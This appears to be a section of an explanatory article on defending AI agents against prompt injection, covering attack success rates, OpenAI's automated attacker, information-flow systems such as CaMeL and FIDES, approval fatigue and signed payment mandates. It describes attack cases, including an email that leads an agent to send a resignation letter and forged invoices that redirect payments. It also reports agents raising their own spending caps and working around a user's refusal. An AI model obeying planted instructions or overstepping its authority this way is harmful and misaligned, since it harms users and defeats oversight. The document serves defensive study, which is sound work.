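In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent. In Gray Swan's test, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten and more than 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The gap is even clearer for Opus 4.6 operating a computer, where the success rate was 17.8% per attempt. At that rate, success would be almost certain within 25 independent attempts, yet all 200 attempts failed against about a fifth of the targets.

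The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. As an extreme case, suppose a model always obeys the attacker in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100, because repetition doesn't help in the 99 safe scenarios. Whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios, applying the simple formula to the average rate overestimates the effect of repetition.

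When one message goes to a million agents, the average of 1,000 hijacks holds even if the outcomes aren't independent, but the actual number may be far from 1,000. Many of the agents will run the same model in the same product, so a message that works on one is likely to work on others. If one message in a thousand worked on every agent and the rest worked on none, the average would still be 1,000, but each message would hijack either all million agents or none. An attacker could test messages on a private copy of the product and send only one that worked.

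Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more dangerous. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gave an attacking model 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. The attacking model saw how the defending model had responded and changed its approach. The defending model remembered nothing from earlier rounds, much as an email assistant might treat each new message on its own.

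Only 0–1% of the attacks succeeded on the attacker's first turn. Over 15 rounds, the success rate was 8.3% against Claude Opus 4.6, 11.1% against GPT-5.4 and as high as 19.0% among the models tested. A conventional test with one attempt per scenario would have made all of these models look almost immune.

It is harder to tell how much of the increase comes from adaptation. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 14% of the time without adaptation, which is more than the rates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Reaching 19.0% would take a chance of about 1.4% per round. The rates alone are therefore better evidence that repeated attempts matter than that adaptation does.

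The benchmark also revealed weaknesses specific to each model. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 but only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The samples were small, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus (36% to 80%) does not overlap with those for the other two models (1% to 30% each). An attacker needs to find only one such weakness, which an average over 21 scenarios hides.

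### OpenAI's automated attacker

A developer can use an automated attacker to look for such weaknesses before criminals do. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes how OpenAI did this in late 2025 for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. It chose this method partly because an attack on an agent may take many steps, and the attacker often learns only at the end whether it has worked.

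While it is still reasoning about an attack, the attacking model can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator works out how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and can repeat this several times.

One of the attacks it found began with an email in the user's inbox that contained hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office message, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The user's request was quite specific and unrelated to the email, so more careful wording would probably not have helped.

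OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, focusing on attacks that still worked. After the update, the agent recognized the resignation attack and asked the user what to do. This shows that OpenAI fixed a known weakness, but not how many similar ones remain.

The automated attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders normally can't, so it may well find some attacks before they do. But a single attacker is likely to miss many others. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of the three had found alone. A company that trains both the attacker and the defender might benefit from using outside attackers too, since its own models could share blind spots.

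### Can results from different developers be compared?

Readers mostly can't compare how well different companies' models resist prompt injection, because the companies publish different kinds of results. At the end of May 2026, VentureBeat compared what four of them had published. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and gave results for repeated attempts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a single score on known attacks delivered through connectors, which link the model to services such as a mailbox. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, although its researchers had written about attacks on earlier Gemini models. Meta, which released its models' weights, used the AgentDojo benchmark. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

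GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't show that the two models are about equally safe. Opus 5's figure is from Gray Swan's test, with the attacker allowed 15 attempts. GPT-6 Sol's score, if it is like the one for GPT-5.5, measures known attacks that don't adapt to the model.

Even figures from the same company may not be comparable. GPT-6 Sol's reported failure rate is more than 50 times GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05%, but the older model had trained against GPT-Red, the attacker in its test, and the two tests are probably different, so the figures are not evidence that the newer model is worse. The fall from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is probably not an accurate measure of progress either, because Gray Swan's tests appear to have changed between the two.

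Comparisons are more reliable when an outside organization gives every model the same test. In Gray Swan's test of late 2025, Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, against which attack success rates reached 92%. But a ranking from a shared test may not hold for other tasks. Jain and colleagues compared the model rankings from their 21 scenarios and found agreement of 0.21, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A business choosing a model for its invoice agent would learn more by attacking that agent repeatedly, with its own tools and safeguards in place, than by comparing system cards.

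## Can a system be built so that a deceived model does no harm?

A developer can limit the harm a deceived model does by letting ordinary code decide which of its requests to carry out. Engineers using this approach assume that some injections will fool the model, so they try to ensure that it still can't send money or data to the wrong place. Code can give guarantees that training and filtering can't, because it applies the same rule however persuasive the attacker's text is. The guarantees are narrow, though, and agents built this way usually complete fewer tasks.

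Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, say that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so they describe six designs for more limited agents. In the most restrictive, the action selector, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service bot built this way could send a customer a link to their last order, and it would be immune to text planted in tool results. However, it couldn't do tasks that require reading those results, such as paying an invoice.

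### Planning before reading

A less restrictive design has the agent write its whole plan before it reads anything from outside. For "pay the invoices in my inbox", the plan would be to search the inbox, extract the details of each invoice and pay it. The harness then runs only those steps. If one email contains an instruction to forward the others, the harness won't forward them, because no step in the plan sends mail.

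Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this "plan-then-execute" and acknowledge its main gap. The plan fixes which tools the agent uses and in what order, but untrusted text can still supply the values passed to those tools. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to a named boss. A planted calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change the text of the message.

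The gap is wider in the invoice task, because the user hasn't named the payees. *PlanGuard* (2026), which proposes such a defence, acknowledges the problem with almost the same request, "Pay the bill in the email". An isolated planner can confirm that paying is the right kind of action, but it has nothing to check the account number against.

### A reader without tools

Some model still has to read untrusted text, such as invoices. In the dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model with no tools reads this text, while a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees the text. The quarantined model's answer goes into a named variable, such as `$account`. The privileged model can then have the harness pay `$account` without seeing the value, which ordinary code fills in just before the payment.

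A simpler version suits sorting tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can cause the model to wrongly mark it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

A short answer leaves little room for an attack, but developers have to choose the length limit carefully. In one of its ten case studies, the *Design Patterns* paper suggests letting a coding agent see outside documentation only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. Willison (2025) points out that an inventive attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a name of that length.

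Researchers at Google DeepMind found a more basic flaw in the dual-model design. Willison (2025) accepts their criticism of his idea in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

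### Labelling values and checking them

Information-flow control addresses this flaw by keeping a record of where each value came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, code works out the labels of the result:

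- the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted;
- readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If the user and supplier A may read one invoice, and the user and supplier B may read another, only the user may read a summary of both.

Code checks each tool call's labels against a policy before the call runs. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if the choice of action and its inputs came from trusted data. The second allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is on that data's list of permitted readers. A developer can require either or both for each tool.

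CaMeL, the system that Google DeepMind proposed alongside its criticism of the dual-model design, applies the same idea to whole programs. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice task, it might look like this:

```
emails = search_mail("invoice")
for email in emails:
    bill = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
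    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Since `bill.account` comes from an email, the interpreter labels it "untrusted". A policy might let a payment through if the account number matches one on the user's list of saved payees, which outsiders can't edit. Banning all untrusted values from payments would be less useful, because it would stop every payment here, including those to regular suppliers.

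Under that policy, the three regular suppliers get their money. Suppose the fourth email is a forged notice that one of them has changed banks. The quarantined model treats the notice as genuine and returns the fraudster's account number, but the interpreter blocks the payment because the number isn't on the list.

Suppose instead that the fourth email is a genuine first invoice from an electrician the user hired. The electrician's account isn't on the list, so the interpreter blocks this payment too. The code can't distinguish the two cases because in both, an outside email supplies the number of an account the user has never paid. The user has to approve the payment or add the electrician to the list.

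The amount also comes from the email, and this policy doesn't check it. Someone posing as a regular supplier could get the user to overpay, although the money would go to the real supplier.

FIDES can also use untrusted text safely by having the planner restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or choosing from a fixed list. The policy can accept such an answer as input to an action because it carries so little information. In the invoice task, the quarantined model could pick a supplier from the saved payees, and the bank's own record could supply the account number. A forged change of bank details would then have no effect, but a genuine change would also have no effect until the user updated the record.

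### What do the guarantees cover?

In Microsoft's tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so separating the two models was not enough on its own. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, but that matters less for FIDES than for a detector, because rewording an email doesn't change its label.

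"None" means that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting them. Across all their tests, they discounted attacks that the policy had in fact blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that only altered some text.

Altered text can still do harm. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The agent then sends the summary to the right person, as the user asked, and breaks no rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a worse case, in which planted text causes an assistant to hide private information in its reply to an attacker's email. A fixed plan could not stop this, though a check on who may read the information could.

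The secrecy guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent pays a bill only when a private bank balance is high enough, the payee learns something about the balance from being paid. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe several such leaks. A program that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number reveals the number to anyone who counts the visits. Error messages and timing can leak information too. Their remedies include limiting how many times such a loop can run and making operations take the same time whatever the data.

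Costa and colleagues allow indirect leaks because preventing them all would mean banning almost any visible action after the agent has read something private. This seems sensible for the invoice task, since a thief would much rather have the payment than a hint about the balance.

All these guarantees also assume that the user's request can be trusted and that the labels are right. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the privileged model receives that text. Tallam and Miller suggest screening the request for suspicious phrases and auditing the agent's answers for instructions aimed at the user. Both would be detectors, which an attacker may evade by rewording the text.

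### Who writes the policy?

A policy can take several forms. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, give examples from three systems. Progent uses lists of calls to allow or deny, such as a rule against listing private code repositories. Cedar, a general language for access rules, states who may do what to which object. CaMeL uses small Python functions, one of which permits a calendar event only if all the people invited are trusted. In that style, the invoice policy might be:

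```
def payment_policy(account):
    if account in saved_payees:
        return Allowed()
    return Denied()
```

The function is easy to write for one user and one tool. A large company may have hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller expect its policies to become inconsistent and full of duplicated rules. They recommend a central set of reusable rules in a purpose-built language. Willison worries more about asking ordinary users to write policies, because he finds this hard himself after two decades of work on application security.

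Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, also think CaMeL's default rules are too strict, because the rules treat all untrusted data as equally dangerous. They would let an agent read public data after a basic check, ask for a light confirmation before it changes the user's own files, and keep full checks for payments and outgoing mail. They expect agents to complete more tasks this way, but they cite studies of ordinary access control and did not test the change on CaMeL.

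A model can also write the policy for each task. In *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), it does this before the agent reads any outside text, and the user confirms the policy. During the task, code compares each tool call with the policy's rules. It blocks calls that match a forbidden pattern, allows those that match a permitted one, and refers the rest to the user.

ClawGuard stopped every attack in AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks, though the undefended models had already resisted at least 92.78% of them. The harder test used "skills", which are files of instructions and scripts that a user installs so that an agent can do a new task. In that test, ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks stopped from 56.67% to 86.67%. It is less effective against skills partly because a skill is supposed to contain instructions, so a separate model has to judge whether they are safe.

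Rules written before the agent reads anything can't include an account number that appears only in an invoice. For a new supplier, ClawGuard would therefore have to either allow payments to any account or ask the user about the specific payment.

### What do the guarantees cost?

Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks an agent on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
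|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In three of the four environments, FIDES recovered some of the performance that an ordinary agent lost under the policies. In the travel environment, the policies blocked very little, and GPT-4o did worse with FIDES because it had trouble working with hidden variables. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's score there rose from 41% to 68%. Some of the performance loss should therefore shrink as models improve.

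Much of the loss in banking won't shrink in this way, because the policies are working as intended. Many of the banking tasks, including the invoice task, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy forbids payments once untrusted text has entered the planner's context.

Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL completed 67% of the AgentDojo tasks. They also say that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that reading ten emails one after another could take more than ten seconds. That estimate uses response times for GPT-4, which is now several generations old. According to internal tests that they don't describe in detail, reusing plans for common requests and extracting structured data with ordinary code cut the delay by up to half.

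### The right action with the wrong payee

Many defences look for actions that the user didn't request. An attacker can avoid them by keeping the requested action and changing one of its values, such as the account number in a payment. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this parameter poisoning. The researchers built 144 test cases on AgentDojo's environments and ran each one with and without planted information. The table shows their results for agents running on Qwen3.6-27B.

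| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% |
| MELON | 79.17% | 86.81% |
| DRIFT | 39.58% | 86.11% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.69% | 43.75% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% |

MELON looks for actions that the agent would take even without the user's request. It barely helps here, because the user did request the payment. DRIFT plans from the user's request and lets a model approve changes to the plan during the task. CaMeL stopped 143 of the 144 attacks, but the agent then completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks.

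AuthorityFlow, the team's own system, tries to decide which source may settle which fact. Before it looks at any proposed payment, it uses the user's request and the descriptions of the tools to draw up a table of permissions, which it then freezes. For example, the bank's payee record might be allowed to determine a supplier's account number, while a comment in an email is not. When the agent proposes a tool call, AuthorityFlow traces each value back to the facts it depends on. It accepts a fact f with evidence E only if

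V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ A(E, f)

where S means that the evidence supports the fact and A means that its source has permission to settle it. The call goes ahead only if every fact passes. Without the permission check, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time.

This is a much better balance than CaMeL's, but it doesn't stop every attack. A language model does the tracing and judging, and when that model was Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded in 24.31% of cases. Wang and colleagues list the model's resistance to adversarial reasoning as something to improve. The system also can't resolve the case of the new electrician. If the instruction "pay the invoices in my inbox" lets an invoice set the account number, a forged invoice can set it too.

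*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) relies more on ordinary code. Software tools often return data such as an email's sender or a bank transfer's recipient in dedicated fields, while an attacker can usually write only in free text, such as the body of a message. SPILLWAY therefore keeps a list of the addresses and accounts that appeared in the dedicated fields. It allows an action if the user named the destination, or if the destination is on the list and doesn't also appear in free text.

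SPILLWAY also removes text that looks like instructions and any claims that a payee's account has changed before the agent reads them. When the destination check refuses a call, a small local model can overrule the refusal, but only if it finds both that the user's task implies this recipient and that the user requested this action. The model never reviews a destination that was in the removed text.

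The main test used AgentDojo's standard attack on three small models. None of the 2,847 attacks caused an agent to send anything to the attacker. Without an attack, the agents completed 52.2% of their tasks with SPILLWAY and 54.0% with no defense. SPILLWAY added less than one model call and half a second per task, while MELON, Progent and DRIFT added between 2.2 and 13.6 calls.

SPILLWAY also did well against stronger attacks. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 56.8% of the time against undefended agents and 0.6% against SPILLWAY. Another set of attacks, tuned to beat Progent, worked on Progent 10–12% of the time and never on SPILLWAY, although Lim and colleagues had used four of the 389 cases to develop their rules. On two fresh sets of banking attacks, 1.4% and none succeeded. But Lim and colleagues replayed attacks prepared in advance, so nobody has yet reported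 how well an attacker could do by revising attacks against SPILLWAY itself.

The invoice task tests the weakest part of the design. A supplier normally prints its account number in the invoice, which is free text, so the basic check would refuse to pay even a regular supplier. Most payments would depend on special rules or on the local model. When Lim and colleagues ran that model without the text removal, it approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had said "pay the bill". With the text removal, SPILLWAY refused the transfer because its rules had detected the attacker's text. Those rules might not detect a plain forged invoice that contains no instructions and doesn't mention a change of account.

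### Are such systems too rigid for open-ended work?

The main objection to fixed plans is that real work rarely follows them. A program may be missing, a website may require a login, or a file may point to another file. Xiang and colleagues argue that an agent which can't revise its plan will fail at the first ordinary error. They also doubt that anyone can write a complete policy in advance for a job such as debugging, where nobody knows at the start which files the agent will need.

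*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark to test this. Its 60 tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each requires the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. Each also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checkout. CaMeL, DRIFT and a defence that picks the agent's tools in advance all lost much of their usefulness. Progent did too, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools. Li and two co-authors had helped design DRIFT, so they had no obvious reason to make such systems look bad.

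Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring a change of plan, so good scores on AgentDojo are weak evidence of how well a system handles open-ended work. Costa and colleagues classify the same tasks differently. They count more than 40% of the banking and messaging tasks as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads, which helps explain why FIDES lost so much there.

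Defenders of the approach reply that an agent can change its plan under supervision. Xiang and colleagues would have a model judge whether a proposed change is reasonable, but show it only a short, structured description of the change and none of the text that prompted it. Such a judge would be much harder to manipulate than one that reads whole emails. The researchers would leave ambiguous cases to the user. Their position paper doesn't report tests of the full design. In *ActGuard* (2026), the agent plans only one step ahead. At each step it predicts which tools it may need next, and an auditor compares the next call with that prediction. An unexpected tool doesn't automatically stop the agent.

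Another approach is to skip the plan and check only the effects of each action. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the command line, where planning is especially difficult because one command can start a program that reads and changes many files. The system, developed mainly at Microsoft, runs each command in an isolated environment and records every file it opens and every site it contacts. The command's label combines the labels of all these inputs. Once the command finishes, Flowsh applies its file changes if the policy allows them. It checks network requests before they leave, since nobody can recall data once it is sent. Files keep their labels, so untrusted text that an agent saves is still marked as untrusted when it is read later.

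Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol, assuming that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote as soon as it read planted text. None of the 40 attacks succeeded. Commands took 0.4 to 1 second each, compared with less than 0.1 second in a simple sandbox, and whole tasks took 17–34% longer.

Flowsh's usefulness depended heavily on whether the agent could ask for approval. On 17 kinds of office task, the agent completed 94.1% of runs without protection, and 58.8% with Flowsh blocking every action it couldn't prove safe. When the agent could refer those actions to an approver who never made a mistake, it completed 88.2% and needed about one approval per task.

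Nearly all the difficulty came from tasks that mix untrusted text with private data, such as paying invoices from an inbox. The agent completed 6 of 27 runs of these tasks without approvals and 21 of 27 with the perfect approver. It completed all 24 runs of the other tasks without approvals.

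## Which actions should an agent be able to take without asking?

The approver in Microsoft's Flowsh tests never made a mistake, but real approvers make many, especially when the requests keep coming. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to decide what it may access, what it may do without asking, and which few decisions are worth a person's attention.

### Two rules of thumb

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Even the ability to display an image can be a way to send data out, as it was in the EchoLeak attack.

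Willison was writing mainly for people who connect tools from different makers to one agent. When a company's own product leaks data, the company can usually close the channel, but nobody can do that for a combination of tools that the user put together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

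- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should have "another reliable means of validation". Code that labels data by origin could presumably serve as one. An agent may also switch properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

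The main difference is in the third property. The trifecta is about stolen data, while Meta's rule also covers payments, deletions and other changes.

| Agent | All of the trifecta? | Needs approval under the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant that reads and deletes mail but can't send anything out | No | Yes |
| Email assistant that also sends mail | Yes | Yes |
| Shopping agent with a prepaid balance and no personal data | No | Yes, if the balance counts as a sensitive system |
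| Shopping agent with the user's saved card and address | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent with private code, outside documentation and internet access | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent in a sandbox with no secrets | No | No |

The trifecta is too loose for the first email assistant, because an attacker could get it to delete the user's mail. The Rule of Two covers this case, but read literally, it would also require approval for filing a newsletter in a folder, because that changes something too. Meta suggests letting an email assistant either read mail only from trusted senders, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Restricting the senders would fail if an attacker had taken over a trusted sender's account.

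Meta would have users of a travel-booking agent confirm every reservation and payment. But a user can confirm a purchase without knowing that an attacker influenced the choice. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) added one claim about stock or a product's lineage to a shop's listing. In 73.3% of tests on a small Gemini model, the agent then chose a more expensive item over a cheaper one on display. The item and price in the basket were accurate, so a confirmation screen would have looked normal.

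Coding agents show how strict the Rule of Two can be. Meta's example is an agent that works inside a company's systems and sees only material from trusted authors, so it couldn't read a stranger's bug report. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a more practical arrangement, in which the agent reads a private project, runs approved tests and proposes a repair, but cannot deploy it. If an attacker plants an instruction to install an unapproved package or switch off a security test, the project's rules block the change. The company also has to restrict outgoing connections, or the agent could still leak the code.

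A sandboxed coding agent satisfies both rules but can still do harm if the user later runs the code it wrote. Neither rule covers an agent that oversteps its authority without an attacker's involvement. Most models did this in the Cornell Tech and Yale study when they raised their own spending caps. Meta says its rule is not meant to cover an agent's own mistakes.

### Checking what leaves

OpenAI's March 2026 approach is to guard the points where a source meets a sink. According to OpenAI, most attacks on ChatGPT try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a third party, and the model usually refuses. When it doesn't, a safeguard called Safe Url tries to detect that information from the conversation is about to be sent out. It then either shows the user what ChatGPT would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

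OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains when an agent can open a web address without asking, given that an attacker may use the address to leak data. The agent can open it automatically if that exact address is in an index of public pages, which OpenAI builds without access to any user's conversations. Otherwise the agent tries another site, or the user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI checks the exact address because some reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a list of reputable sites would not be enough protection.

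A web address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. The agent's choice between several public addresses could still reveal a little, as with the indirect leaks from CaMeL and FIDES. OpenAI promises only to prevent unnoticed leaks through the address itself, and the check does not verify that a page is trustworthy.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI also advises users to browse logged out when possible and to give explicit instructions. An agent can't reach the user's mailbox or bank through a logged-out browser. This doesn't interfere with comparing prices, but it makes paying invoices impossible. Narrow instructions are easy to give, but they would not have stopped the resignation-letter attack. The Decoder objects that comparing injection to ordinary scams shifts responsibility for a technical flaw onto users. That is fair, but the user is still the one who knows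 whether a task needs a login.

### What can a person judge from a prompt?

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains full invoice rows instead of totals.

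In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used this example and tested whether a better prompt would help. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
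| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two could be chance, but both did much better than the short description. But people with the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe. Someone who meets one unsafe request in a thousand has less reason to look closely. Hossain and colleagues also used their record of where each file came from to block actions automatically, which cut the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

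Permission prompts from coding agents are often harder to judge, because they show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. The paper found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, the agent acted without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

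*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also tell the user whether the action can be undone. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. Refusing one command is of limited use if the agent can reach the same result with another.

### Approval as a habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

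Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers were probably less careful because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. But the gap between the testers and auto mode is very large, and the decline over a session would be a problem even for people who start out more careful.

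Claude Code's auto mode lets safe actions go ahead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps.

In an outside test of auto mode, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. This shows little about how much protection auto mode adds, because attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without it. The safety company Apollo Research ran a harder test, writing attacks to find weak points in auto mode's check. The check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

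People outside the software industry seem to have similar trouble. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, although no attacker was involved. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they blocked about 40%.

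The rules did so little because 81% of them were "ask" rules, and the participants then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since one of the actions was a harmless call to confirm a flight. Sixteen "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone having to notice them. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules, the time saved was too small to be sure of.

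*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how hijacked agents deceive their users, offers a plausible explanation for this kind of inattention. People who receive an unexpected email may ask whether it is safe, but the study argues that people who have given an agent a job mostly want to know whether it is finished. Claude Code's users do reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so one question about a whole plan may get more thought than 50 questions about commands.

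### Where should a spending limit sit?

A spending limit works even when the user is tired, provided the agent can't change it. A prompt injection may override a limit written in the agent's prompt, and a limit in a settings file is little better if the agent can edit files. The bank or payment service is a better place for it, because every payment has to pass through there and ordinary code can refuse those over the limit. OpenAI's enterprise guide similarly recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

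Even a limit set at the payment service fails if the agent can approve an increase, as it could with Circle's emailed passcodes. The limit has to cover total spending over a period as well as each payment, or an attacker can make many small payments. The maximum loss is then the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before anyone notices, so a user with a limit of $200 a day who checks the account weekly could lose $1,400.

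A spending limit doesn't control what an agent spends the money on. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The seller and the price may both be allowed, but renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

### Signed payment authorizations

Some payment companies want users to sign the limits, so that the other parties to a purchase can check them. Google has given its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body whose payments group has chairs from Mastercard and Visa. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls a signed authorization a mandate. When the user won't be present for the purchase, it works as follows:

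1. The agent drafts the limits, such as the permitted sellers and a price range. The user reads and signs them on a screen that no AI model controls. The signed mandate names the agent's cryptographic key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent shops, and the seller signs the final basket and price.
3. The agent signs two further mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash, a short fingerprint of the seller's signed basket.
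4. The seller and the company that provides the payment card check, in ordinary code, that the purchase fits the user's limits. If it doesn't, they refuse it.

If the user is present, they approve the final basket directly. In both cases, the fingerprint ties the payment to one basket, so the check fails if someone tries to use it for another (*Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). The signed records are also evidence if the user disputes the charge.

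AP2's designers assume that an attacker may control the agent. In their security document, which Louck and colleagues quote, they call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and rely on the limits to contain the damage. But someone has to fill in those limits, and Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them out and that the software enforces no limits when the list is empty.

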